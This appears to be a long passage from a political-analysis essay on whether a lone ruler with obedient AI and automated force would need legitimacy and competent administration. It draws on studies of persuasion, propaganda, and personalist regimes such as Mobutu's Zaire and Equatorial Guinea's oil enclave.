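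If drones can find a wet lawn and fine its owner at a cost of 50 cents, the same belief saves the ruler only $750,000. AI therefore makes legitimacy less valuable when machines can cheaply check whether people obey a rule. It reduces that value less when acts are hard to observe, such as a farmer's decision to report the first signs of a cattle disease when he may lose his herd for it. Machines could test every herd in the country each week, but that would cost far more than flying over gardens.

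The best-known evidence that people's beliefs about authority affect their obedience comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and he interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts, their opinions of both, and how often they broke everyday laws. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say that they complied. They were also more likely to see the authorities as legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair. Besides winning, they wanted honest, neutral officials who let them put their side and treated them with respect.

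*The role of procedural justice and legitimacy in shaping public support* reports two later surveys of New Yorkers. They compared how people's responses to the police were affected by legitimacy and by their views on the risk of punishment, how well the police fought crime and whether the police served everyone equally. Legitimacy again had a strong influence.

These surveys rely on people's own accounts of how law-abiding they are. They also can't easily show that belief causes obedience, because someone brought up to respect rules may both obey the law and think well of judges. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that research had not yet shown that treating people more fairly makes them break fewer laws. The surveys also come from cities where people could vote out the mayor, so their finding may not apply to a population that has no say at all.

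Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that controlling people through threats can undermine their own commitment to rules. If this is right, automated enforcement could also make people less willing to comply without it. For example, a household that used to save water out of duty may start to save it only when a drone is overhead.

### Three pillars and what later tests found

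Tyler studied individuals, but political scientists have asked whether legitimacy keeps whole regimes in power. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argued that lasting autocracies combine legitimation, repression and co-optation (tying important people such as generals and business owners to the regime). Legitimation reduces the risk of a popular uprising, repression keeps opponents from organising, and co-optation prevents splits within the elite.

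Gerschewski thought repression too costly to sustain a regime alone in the long run, and quoted a saying attributed to the French statesman Talleyrand, that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them. Automated force would weaken that argument by making repression cheaper. The ruler would also have fewer generals to please, and so less need for co-optation. Gerschewski also argued that present-day autocrats depend on their subjects in more ways than the unconstrained tyrants of the past did. If AI fully replaced the people who do the state's work, such tyrants might return.

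He acknowledged in 2013 that the evidence for legitimation was anecdotal, and later tests have given it mixed support. Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant found in 2014 that the three pillars explained little about which autocracies survived competitive elections. Schneider and Maerz (2017), in *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, reanalysed the same data, on elections from 1990 to 2009, to examine combinations of pillars. They found that no pillar mattered by itself. Certain combinations identified stable regimes fairly well, but the model did poorly at explaining why other regimes broke down. They also warned that the available measures of legitimacy have serious weaknesses.

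Yavuz (2025), in *Ideology as a Legitimation Tool for Authoritarian Regimes*, used data from 1900 to 2023 and found that regimes that relied more on ideological claims were more likely to survive and tended to be more repressive. But Yavuz measured the regimes' claims, not whether people believed them.

Gerschewski's later study, *A Systematic Test* (2023), compared all the autocratic regimes in East Asia since 1945 and identified soft repression as the most important condition for stability. Soft repression includes surveillance, low-level harassment and keeping people out of jobs and universities, all of which AI could do cheaply for a whole population. The introduction to the same book, *Autocracies as “Organized Certainty”?*, describes two strategies that held such regimes together. One mobilises people behind the ruler, and the other encourages them to stay out of politics. The second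 seems to suit a ruler with AI much better, because it requires very little belief.

All of these studies measure whether a regime survived, and all the regimes had human soldiers. The studies provide little evidence about how well a ruler could run a health service for people who merely tolerate him.

### Whether AI could talk people into it

If acceptance is useful, the ruler might try to produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was an AI or a human, and rated it again. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters were paid to research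 the subjects in advance.

The figures below are points on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured each shift against people who had only chatted about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
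| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false, which would help a ruler willing to deceive people.

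But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

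A ruler could repeat the conversation. Talking to ten million adults for 14 minutes each month would take about 2.3 million hours. That is full-time work for about 15,000 canvassers, but AI could do it easily. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. People might become more convinced each time, or they might get bored. They might also learn to sound convinced, which would make it hard for the ruler to tell whether the programme worked.

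The subject of the conversation also matters. Most people have few strong feelings about a policy proposal in a survey, but they know a good deal about their ruler, and some have relatives in his prisons. In the experiments, AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Changing people's opinions also doesn't create a sense of duty, since they can come to agree with the ruler about water meters and still think he has no right to rule.

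Long exposure may do more than any single message. In *Framing Foreign Aid*, Shen and Huang found that Chinese respondents already strongly supported their government's foreign aid and that new arguments about it had no effect on average. They think the likely reason is that people had heard the official account for years. If so, a ruler who controls the schools and the news for a generation might achieve what a chatbot can't in 14 minutes. He could also forbid anyone to argue back, an advantage the experiments didn't test.

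### Propaganda that nobody believes

Much of the propaganda in existing autocracies doesn't seem designed to convince anyone. Haifeng Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* tests an explanation for this. If a state can fill every screen with boasts that people laugh at and nobody dares to object, people learn that the state is strong and that everyone else knows it too. They may then decide not to protest, even if they like the government less.

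In April 2016 Huang ran an online experiment with 598 people in China. One group read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, China's leader, another read a newspaper attack on a businessman who had criticised him, and a third read a report claiming that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. A control group read nothing. Taken together, the three groups that read propaganda had a lower opinion of the country and its government than the control group, and more interest in moving abroad. But they were also less willing to join a protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

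People exposed to the propaganda also expressed worse opinions of the government. If it had only made them more careful about what they told a researcher, they would have kept those opinions to themselves. The sample was small and the protest was hypothetical, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A ruler with police robots on every corner has less need to show his strength through crude propaganda, such as bad poetry. If he uses it anyway, people may protest less, but some engineers may emigrate.

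Subtler propaganda seems able to persuade. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that stirring nationalist videos made Chinese viewers more hostile to foreigners, and that the effect was still present five to seven days later. Viewers also became more likely to sign a petition asking Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. AI could make a different video for each viewer. Rulers have often used anger at another country to gain acceptance at home, but a viewer can be angry at Japan without accepting the Chinese government.

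### Acceptance through results

The ruler could also try to earn acceptance by governing well. Gerschewski borrows a distinction between specific support, which people give in return for what a government does for them, and diffuse support, which they give because of what the government stands for. Good services bring specific support directly. In Mexico, where one party held the presidency for most of the twentieth century, voters backed that party in times of growth. China's Communist Party regained support after it crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989, partly through economic growth and partly through nationalism and ideology.

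AI might make it easier for a ruler to be accepted. Most people deal with the state when they need a doctor, a permit or a pension, and a ruler whose machines provided all three quickly and without bribes would compare well with many elected governments. Tyler's findings suggest that the manner of service would matter too. An AI official could listen to every claimant for as long as she wanted to talk, explain the decision and stay polite. Some claimants might well feel better treated than they do now, even if they lost. It is harder to say whether they would still feel that way after learning that no appeal could succeed against the ruler's wishes.

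Claiming good results can help a ruler for a while, even if the claims are false. Xiang and Neo, in *Political fact checking and its effects on public attitudes*, surveyed 2,236 people in China and found that false good news about the economy and air pollution benefited the government. Such news probably works less well on people whose own wages have stopped.

The usual objection is that people stay grateful to a ruler only while the results last. Gerschewski calls the need to deliver results a possible "Trojan horse" for autocrats, because it encourages people to judge them. In the 1970s, East Germany's government came under pressure to offer better living standards instead of a distant utopia, and then failed to provide them. People in Tunisia and Egypt put up with their rulers in exchange for tolerable economic conditions until the Arab Spring of 2011. In Mexico, younger voters who had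 never known the good years helped vote out the ruling party in 2000.

The Mexican case suggests that people can also stop giving a government credit for its successes. If AI cut the wait for a hospital appointment from ten weeks to one, patients who remembered the old wait would be grateful, but their children would think one week was normal and notice the wait only if it grew to two.

Elected governments also lose support in bad years, but voters can replace the government and keep the system. When one man governs alone with AI, people who are angry about the hospitals have nobody else to blame, although he could try to shift the blame by publicly replacing a few machines. Automated force would probably keep him in office through the bad years, but using it violently could undermine his claim to rule by results. Gerschewski argues in *When Hard Repression Backfires* that the two conflict.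 A ruler who had spent twenty years earning a reputation for good hospitals could lose it in a day by firing on people who complained about them.

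## Why personal rule wears down administration

Many states under a single ruler never had good hospitals, but in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the hospitals, roads and tax offices got worse the longer Mobutu Sese Seko ruled. The usual explanation is largely that he had to fear his officials, reward them and play them off against one another. A ruler with obedient machines in place of officials would not have to do this, so the machines would probably prevent some of the decay, but not all of it.

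### Personalist and sultanistic regimes

In a personalist regime, one person, rather than a party or an army, controls policy and appointments. A ruling party and security services may exist, but they have no independent control over the leader, according to CNAS (2021), an American security think tank.

Weber called rule patrimonial when a traditional ruler's administration and army are "purely personal instruments of the master". He called it sultanism, an extreme form of personal rule, when such a ruler acts mainly at his own discretion. Historians now doubt that the Ottoman sultans governed this way, but the term is still in use.

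Chehabi and Linz's *A Theory of Sultanism* applies the idea to modern states. In a sultanistic regime, people serve the ruler out of fear and for rewards, not because they believe in an ideology or in his special mission. He gives posts to relatives, friends and business partners, and keeps overriding the bureaucracy's rules with his personal decisions. Chehabi and Linz say no regime fits the description perfectly, but Rafael Trujillo's in the Dominican Republic and Jean-Claude Duvalier's in Haiti came close.

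An administration of obedient machines would fit Weber's definition of a personal instrument better than any human staff has. But it would not have to be sultanistic, because the ruler could tell it to follow published rules and then not interfere.

The best-known measures of personalism come from *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and their related research on about 200 dictatorships since the Second World War. One measure sorts regimes into types, such as personalist, military or dominant-party. The other is a score that can change from year to year, based on eight questions, including whether the ruler personally controls the security services, has created his own armed force, chooses the party's executive committee, and promotes officers for loyalty. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright finds that personalism is distinct from how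 undemocratic a regime is. None of the eight questions is about whether the ministries work, so a link between personalism and bad administration would not be true by definition.

### Why a ruler weakens his own officials

In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why weak and frightened rulers hire mediocre people, which is one part of the decay. In their model, a ruler picks a chief minister, whom an enemy may later try to bribe. An able minister is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, so he is more dangerous to employ. The ruler can't solve this with threats, because he can punish only the traitors who fail, or with promised rewards, because nobody can make him keep his promises.

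A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose an able finance minister is worth 10 a year to the ruler but has a 5 per cent chance each year of helping to overthrow him. A dull one is worth 4 and has a 1 per cent chance. If losing power would cost the ruler V, he prefers the able minister only when

10 − 0.05V > 4 − 0.01V

This means the ruler will hire the able minister only if V is below 150. A ruler who could retire comfortably might put V at 100 and hire the able minister. One who expects to be executed might put it at 1,000, and he will choose the dull one.

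Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin himself calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how such regimes work but is of little use for exact forecasts. Gehlbach is working on a newer theory in which the right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place.

Rulers also protect themselves by moving officials in and out of office. Duvalier reshuffled his cabinet about twice a year, according to Chehabi and Linz. If half the ministers kept their posts in each reshuffle, a minister had a one in 64 chance of lasting three years, so he had little reason to start a three-year project. Mobutu's foreign minister Nguza Karl-I-Bond broke with him, fled to Belgium and was sentenced to death, then repented, returned and became prime minister. Other officials in Zaire could see that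 their careers depended on Mobutu's mood.

Duplicating agencies serves the same purpose. A ruler who fears a coup may keep several armed forces, encourage them to spy on one another and have each commander report directly to him. This makes it harder for the generals to combine against him, but also to fight a war together.

The ruler then has to pay all these people. Letting them live off their posts costs him nothing at first and gives him evidence against each of them. A customs officer who takes bribes needs the ruler's protection and can't easily complain about anyone else.

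Some rulers also hire good technocrats, often to please foreign lenders. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos let technocrats write economic plans that helped secure foreign loans, then allowed so many exceptions that the plans had little effect. Businesses in such a country also have trouble planning. Suppose a bakery depends on 20 rules on matters like flour imports, bread prices and rent, and the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of overriding each one in a given year. The chance that all 20 stay in force for the year is about 12 per cent.

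### Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu took power in a coup in November 1965 and held it for more than 31 years. The state he took over was already weak. At independence in 1960, the Congo had fewer than 30 university graduates, and Belgians held nearly all the senior administrative posts. The army mutinied within a week, and the mining province of Katanga soon declared independence.

Chehabi and Linz note that he began by strengthening the state after a period of decay, subduing the regions and bringing in young technocrats. The economy grew in most years until 1974. A weak state may have helped him into power, but the state was getting stronger when he started to damage it.

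In November 1973 Mobutu announced that Zairians would take over foreign-owned shops, plantations and small firms. Many of these businesses went to politicians and officials, some of whom sold the stock and didn't replace it. Goods disappeared from the shops, and by 1976 Mobutu was inviting many of the former owners back.

The state's finances deteriorated next. The price of copper, which brought in about two-thirds of export earnings, fell by more than half in 1974, and from 1975 Zaire could not keep up with its foreign debts. This was partly bad luck, but there was also misuse of public money. In 1978 the International Monetary Fund placed a German central banker, Erwin Blumenthal, in the Bank of Zaire to restore order, and he found that the president and his circle were treating the bank's money as their own. He left after about a year, and in 1982 he wrote that Zaire's creditors had no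 chance of getting their money back.

Public services decayed throughout this period. By common estimates, the country had about 140,000 kilometres of usable road at independence and about 20,000 in the 1980s. Teachers, nurses and soldiers charged the public because their pay fell behind prices or didn't arrive. Mobutu more or less approved, telling an audience in 1976 that people could steal a little, cleverly, as long as they didn't get rich overnight. Unpaid soldiers could live on what they took from lorries at roadblocks, but this gave farmers less reason to send food to town and left the state with less trade to tax.

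The copper mines lasted longer because they paid for everything else. The state mining company, Gécamines, still produced more than 450,000 tonnes of copper a year in the mid-1980s. After years of neglected maintenance, part of its largest underground mine caved in in 1990. By 1994, annual output had fallen to about 30,000 tonnes.

Army discipline broke down as the currency lost its value. Unpaid paratroopers looted the capital in September 1991. In January 1993 soldiers rioted again after the government paid them in new five-million-zaire notes, which traders refused to accept. Average prices in 1994 were more than 200 times those of 1993. By the end of Mobutu's rule, income per person had fallen by more than half since 1974, and the country owed about $13 billion.

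Mobutu kept a few things working. His presidential guard, more than 10,000 men drawn largely from his own ethnic group, got better pay and equipment than the regular army. His home town, Gbadolite, had palaces, a power supply and a runway long enough for Concorde. He also kept drawing cash from the budget. The political scientist William Reno cites official figures that put 95 per cent of the 1992 budget at the president's discretion, while the World Bank's estimate was about 65 per cent.

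In August 1996 Mobutu went to Switzerland for cancer treatment. A rebellion backed by Rwanda and Uganda began in the east that autumn, and much of the regular army fled or looted instead of fighting. The rebels crossed the country and reached the capital in about seven months. Mobutu died in exile in September 1997.

For most of his rule he had what he needed to stay in office, including an effective guard, foreign friends and a divided opposition, but much of the rest of the state had stopped working several years before he lost power.

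### What the cross-country figures show

Zaire might have decayed even without personal rule, as some other countries did. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, tested whether personal rule slows growth, using data on up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. Under one set of definitions, income grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise be.

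Those averages could be misleading, because a poor, badly run country may be easier for one man to take over. So the researchers compared each country with itself before and after a change of regime, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography or colonial history. They also controlled for worldwide good and bad years and for the country's income in each of the previous four years, because economic crises often bring down governments.

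The table shows how much lower or higher income was under personalist rule than under other autocracies in the first year after a change.

| How the researchers identified personal rule | Difference in income | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's hold on offices and freedom from army and party | −1.0% | Yes |
| The same, with a different definition of autocracy | −1.1% | Yes |
| Few or no branches of government that can veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
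| Geddes and colleagues' regime types | −0.6% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' yearly score | +0.1% | No |
| Few limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | No |
| Weak courts, legislature and auditors | +0.2% | No |

The penalty appears in three of seven tests. Blattman and colleagues emphasise the narrower pattern that autocracies did worse than democracies when power was concentrated in one person or a small elite, while other autocracies did about as well as democracies. That seems a fair reading. But the measures of personalism are only weakly correlated (0.12 to 0.46), and some classify Mao's rule as personalist while others do not. Someone who preferred Geddes and colleagues' yearly score would conclude that personalism made no difference.

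The method also can't fully separate cause from effect. Suppose a country's tax office starts to fail, and a strongman uses the disorder to take control. If the failure damages the economy only later, it won't show up in the previous four years of income, and the damage will be wrongly counted as an effect of the strongman's rule.

Evidence about administration itself is more mixed. When Blattman and colleagues identified personalist regimes by their lack of veto powers, these regimes had lower school enrolment, higher child mortality, lower tax revenue and weaker states than other autocracies. When they used the ruler's control of offices instead, personalist regimes and other autocracies both had weaker states than democracies, by almost exactly the same amount. These calculations controlled for earlier state strength and income, so they deal somewhat better with the possibility that weak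 states produce personal rulers.

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) uses data on more than 180 political units, some going back to 1789. Single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, and growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies. Some of the comparisons are of changes within the same country, but much of the evidence is descriptive and can't show whether regime type affects growth or growth affects regime type.

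Peter Evans and James Rauch (1999) asked experts how the main economic agencies in 35 countries hired and promoted people between 1970 and 1990. Countries that recruited on merit and offered officials a predictable career grew faster, even after accounting for their initial income and schooling. This evidence is suggestive at best, because fast growth could itself have paid for better officials, but it concerns the same practices that a frightened ruler abandons.

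### Singapore and Chile

Singapore scored near the top of Evans and Rauch's list. Lee Kuan Yew, its prime minister from 1959 to 1990, dominated its politics, sued critics and detained opponents without trial. Income per person rose from about $430 in 1960 to nearly $12,000 in 1990, before adjusting for inflation. It's hard to say how much of that growth he caused. Easterly and Pennings note that people readily credit growth to famous autocrats such as Lee. Singapore also had a busy port and a civil service left by the British.

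Blattman and colleagues class Singapore as an institutionalised autocracy, because Lee governed through the People's Action Party. The party had its own leadership, and a commission recruited officials largely on merit. Corruption investigators could pursue people close to the top. In 1986 they questioned the minister for national development, Teh Cheang Wan, over two large bribes, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. When Lee prepared to step down, he preferred Tony Tan as his successor, but the younger ministers chose Goh Chok Tong, and Lee accepted their choice.

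Chile is some evidence that scholars do not simply call a regime institutionalised whenever it turns out well. Most measures class Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship of 1973 to 1990 as personalist. His government murdered thousands of people and presided over a severe slump in 1982, but its ministries kept working, and infant deaths fell from about 65 per 1,000 births to about 16.

Personal rule doesn't always ruin an administration. Pinochet inherited an old and fairly professional civil service, and he gave his economists a lot of freedom. He also had colleagues who could refuse him. When he lost a 1988 referendum on staying in power, the head of the air force publicly admitted the result that night, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers.

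### What obedient machines would repair

If obedient machines replaced the officials, the loyalty-competence trade-off would mostly disappear. In the finance minister example, the chance of betrayal would be zero whether the machine was able or dull, so the ruler would choose the able one however much he feared losing power. He would have no reason to reshuffle ministries twice a year. He might still run two systems side by side, but to catch errors rather than prevent a coup.

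The trade-off between loyalty and competence could return wherever people still maintain the machines. An engineer who can change what the police robots obey is far more dangerous to a ruler than a finance minister is. A nervous ruler might give that job to his nephew, and if the nephew is incompetent, every ministry that uses the system will suffer. The problem goes away only if machines replace people entirely and maintain one another.

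Machines would also stop most theft by officials, because they have no relatives to favor and don't need an income to live on. In Zaire this might have prevented a great deal of damage, since petty theft by thousands of unpaid people, such as extortion at roadblocks, harmed the roads, schools and trade that ordinary people relied on.

Much of the money in Zaire went to Mobutu. Chehabi and Linz observe that sultanistic rulers accept some administrative improvement if it helps them extract more from society. A treasury run by AI could have found every unpaid tax and sent Mobutu the proceeds the same day. He would no longer have needed to share the money with generals and ministers. He would have decided whether the public got any of the savings.

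### Arbitrary orders and the lack of refusal

Better officials would have made Mobutu's seizure of foreign businesses in 1973 less harmful. AI systems could have shown him beforehand which goods would run short, then run the shops competently and ordered new stock. But owning a shop in Zaire would have been no safer, because Mobutu could have taken it away again with another announcement.

Automation might make arbitrary orders more common. Today, a ruler who wants to change the tariff on flour needs people to draft the decree, tell the ports and collect the money. Any of them may be slow, and he may have forgotten the order by the time they finish. Machines could carry out a midnight order before the ports open in the morning.

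An AI administration could also adapt faster to a ruler's constant changes. It could recalculate the budget after each exemption, show the ruler what the exemption cost and warn the bakeries. The changes would then do less damage than they do with a human ministry, but a baker still wouldn't know next year's rules when deciding whether to buy an oven.

Human officials sometimes refuse an order, resign over it, or lose the file. How much a country loses when machines replace them depends on how willing they were to resist the ruler. Few people around Mobutu refused him anything, so his country would have lost little if they had been replaced. In Chile, replacing the commanders with machines could have kept Pinochet in power in 1988.

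The ruler could build some resistance into the system by requiring every large order to wait 30 days and having another AI argue against it. This would stop many impulsive mistakes, perhaps more than a frightened cabinet would. But he could cancel the waiting period as easily as he could break a promise to investors, and he would be most tempted to cancel it when he was angry or certain he was right.

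### Ageing and succession

A ruler's judgement can fail while he still has full authority. People around him often hide this, but sometimes they also deal with it. The Portuguese dictator António de Oliveira Salazar suffered a brain haemorrhage in 1968 after a fall, and the president replaced him as prime minister. Salazar recovered enough to hold meetings, and until he died in 1970 his visitors let him believe he was still governing.

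Machines that obeyed only Salazar would have kept carrying out his orders. He could have told them in advance to stop if he lost his mental capacity, but then someone or something would have had to decide when that had happened. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had a group of doctors certify that the elderly president was unfit, and took over that day. Whoever controls a test meant to protect the country from a confused ruler can also use it to remove a healthy one.

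A ruler's death is harder to plan for than a reshuffle. In rich countries, about two in five men aged 75 die within ten years. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) explains why dictators put off choosing an heir. A successor may have a lot of power over the old ruler's fate, so the ruler needs his loyalty. But having no successor also weakens the regime, because everyone starts preparing for a fight over who will rule next. Ageing leaders in Egypt, Libya, Zimbabwe and elsewhere went years without handing any real power to a successor, and their succession plans failed.

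Egorov and Sonin think an institutionalised ruling party can solve the problem. Mexico's ruling party replaced the president regularly for decades, and China's Communist Party rotated its leaders for a time after Mao. A party can do this because many of its members have their own careers to protect and can insist that the leader step down. An AI ruler with no staff would have no such party.

Obedient machines could make the handover more orderly. The ruler could secretly name a successor and order the machines to obey that person after his death. No general could contest the choice, because the whole armed force would start obeying the successor at once. That could prevent the kind of civil war that has followed the deaths of many rulers.

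An heir who knew he would inherit every police robot in the country would have a strong reason to remove the ruler early. If the ruler kept the heir's name secret, the heir might be unprepared to govern, or might die before the ruler did. If the ruler named no heir, the robots would either stop when he died or continue to carry out his instructions, and anyone who could change those instructions might be able to take over the country.

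Chehabi and Linz point out that sultanistic rule fuses the regime with the state, which leaves the state less usable after the ruler is gone. According to Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, personalist regimes that collapse tend to give way to new dictatorships, as in the Congo after Mobutu, or to failed states, as in Somalia after Siad Barre. AI could make the fusion literal, since if the pension system accepted instructions only from the ruler, his death might stop the payments. He could prevent this fairly easily by letting routine services run under standing rules, but he might not want any part of the state to work without him.

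### Whether the record still applies

All the regimes in these studies had human officials, so we can't tell from them how fast an economy would grow under a ruler without any. The explanations for the growth penalty may still apply. Blattman and colleagues link it to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Low investment comes largely from owners' fear of the ruler, which honest machines don't remove. Automated force might prevent riots and civil wars, while public services would depend on whether the ruler wanted to provide them.

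Machines would be best at repairing the decay caused by mediocre and corrupt officials. The case studies describe this decay vividly, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that personal rule discourages investment. Replacing every official in Zaire with a capable machine would probably have kept the clinics staffed and the roads open for as long as Mobutu paid for them, but it would not have stopped him from taking most of the 1992 budget.

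Knutsen's finding that autocracies vary so much may be the more useful guide. Officials spoil some of a ruler's good plans and delay some of his bad ones. Without them, results would depend more on what he wanted and how often he interfered. A ruler who set sensible rules and kept to them could do better than any past dictator who had to work through frightened subordinates. One who liked to improvise could do damage much faster than Mobutu, who took more than two decades to run down his country's copper mines.

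## Guarded enclaves and abandoned hinterlands

Mobutu's guard and home town kept working long after most of Zaire's roads and clinics had failed. A ruler could choose such an arrangement, called enclave rule, from the start. He would guard and serve the places that matter to him, such as a mine, a port and a data centre, and leave the rest of the country ungoverned. He would need no teachers, tax inspectors or road crews for most of his territory, so a handful of people with obedient machines could probably manage this long before they could run a country like Britain. But people would still live in the rest of the country, and what happened there could affect the enclaves.

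### Angola's oil and Zambia's copper

In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson took Angola as his clearest example of such an enclave. He argued that oil companies invest in separate sites and skip the land between them. He was disputing James Scott's view that global capitalism did on a larger scale what governments had done when they imposed standard maps, measures and plans on whole countries.

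In the early 2000s Angola produced about a million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it offshore, which brought the government about $5 billion a year. The oil companies imported almost all their equipment and flew in foreign crews on short contracts. In the coastal province of Cabinda, the crews lived in a gated compound called Malongo, which still had landmines around it from the civil war. They travelled between the compound and the airport by helicopter, bypassing the town. The United Nations ranked Angola 161st out of 173 countries for human development. The oil money came to only $300 to $400 per Angolan, too little to make everyone comfortable but enough to pay for many clinics.

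Zambia's copper mines had developed very differently. They needed about a hundred thousand workers, and the companies built towns for them with housing, schools, hospitals, cinemas and sports clubs. The miners formed a union that the government could not ignore. Ferguson noticed that newer mines were becoming more like oilfields, because better machinery and isolated sites reduced their need for local people. A fully automated mine would need almost nobody.

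Disorder elsewhere in a country doesn't necessarily keep investors out of an enclave. Ferguson cites figures for 1994–96, when the five African countries that received the most foreign investment were all in the riskiest category. Angola, Zaire and Equatorial Guinea led the list.

Enclaves need some competent management. *Business success, Angola-style* (Soares de Oliveira, 2007) describes how Angola's national oil company, Sonangol, built technical and managerial skill inside one of the world's worst-governed states, because the country's rulers protected it from the way they ran everything else. AI might make such a company easier to create.

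Ferguson calls his account a highly simplified sketch, and Angola has changed since he wrote it. After the civil war ended in 2002, the government used oil money and Chinese loans to rebuild roads and railways far from the coast. A ruler with income from an enclave can neglect the rest of the country, but doesn't have to.

### Why rulers leave places alone

Some rulers neglect services out of fear. Reno (2017), in *Fictional States & Atomized Public Spheres*, argues that ministries that serve the public can threaten a ruler, as a strong army can. An ambitious health minister, for example, can use clinics to win a following. After surviving a coup attempt in 1978, President Siad Barre of Somalia gave up on building a strong army and a development programme and relied instead on patronage networks that competed for his favour. Reno (1998), in *The Distinctive Political Logic of Weak States*,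 also argues that such rulers drop teachers and health workers, who cost money and do little to control rivals.

Obedient AI would remove much of this reason for neglect, since a system that ran the clinics would not try to become president. The ruler might still worry that people would meet and organise in a school, but an AI teacher could report on them.

Rulers have another reason to neglect distant, thinly populated regions, which cost more per resident to govern. Jeffrey Herbst (2000), in *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, points out that sub-Saharan Africa had 13.6 people per square kilometre in 1975, about the same as Europe in 1500. Europe had 99.9 in 1975. If a district office costs $100,000 a year and covers 1,000 square kilometres, it costs about $1 per resident at Europe's 1975 density and more than $7 at sub-Saharan Africa's.

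European rulers also had neighbours who would seize a weakly held province, so they built forts and sent officials to the frontier even at a loss. African states have rarely faced that danger, so their leaders could weigh what a remote region cost against what it brought in. A ruler whose drones deter invasion would have the same freedom. The economist James Robinson doubts that sparse population held African states back as much as Herbst says, since places that had more people before colonial rule were on average worse off after it.

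In *Estado, Democratización y ciudadanía*, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1993) imagined colouring a map of each country by how well the state and its laws work. Blue areas have effective officials and laws that apply to everyone, green areas have officials everywhere but the law applies unequally, and brown areas have little or nothing of either. He thought Norway would be mostly blue, and Brazil and Peru mostly brown.

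O'Donnell's brown areas still have governors, judges and policemen, but these officials work for local bosses. A peasant there may be able to vote freely but have no hope of suing his landlord. The bosses also have influence in the capital, where their members of parliament trade votes for money and jobs. A single ruler without a parliament could more easily deny them that influence, though he might still need to bargain with whoever controlled the road to his mine.

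### Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea has about 1.7 million people, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea*. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979, and in the 1990s companies found large oil reserves off the coast. The table sets figures from the boom years beside recent ones, but the two columns use different measures, so they can't show exactly how much changed.

| | During the oil boom | Recently |
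|---|---|---|
| Income per head | GDP of over $26,000 | National income of $4,134 in 2024, at 2015 prices |
| Poverty | Almost two-thirds lived on less than $1 a day | 61% poor in 2025 |
| Spending on people | Education 3% and health under 2% of the 2011 budget | Health, education and social protection: about 2% of GDP |
| Living conditions | Worsening access to health care and schooling | Life expectancy 60.7 years; 24% without electricity, 32.4% without piped water |

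The boom-time figures on income, poverty and access come from the *Equatorial Guinea Factsheet* by the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), a human rights organisation. The recent figures come from the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea*, except the one for social spending, which allAfrica reports from a World Bank statement. Two per cent of recent national income would be about $80 per person a year for health, schools and social protection combined.

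The government did spend heavily, but mostly on construction. Human Rights Watch's *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) cites an IMF estimate that Oyala, a new capital in the jungle, would take half of the 2016 budget. Human Rights Watch found that infrastructure took 82 per cent of the 2011 budget, and that 45 countries with similar incomes per head spent at least four times as much on health and education. It blames self-dealing, in which officials profit from state contracts. A ruler who profits from building contracts has a reason to build roads even if he doesn't care about the people who use them.

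CESR also reported that child deaths rose during the boom. This is hard to reconcile with the large fall in infant deaths in Eibl and Hertog's figures, unless most of that fall came before the oil. The country publishes few statistics, and in 2017 Human Rights Watch could find no budget breakdown more recent than 2011, so neither trend is very certain.

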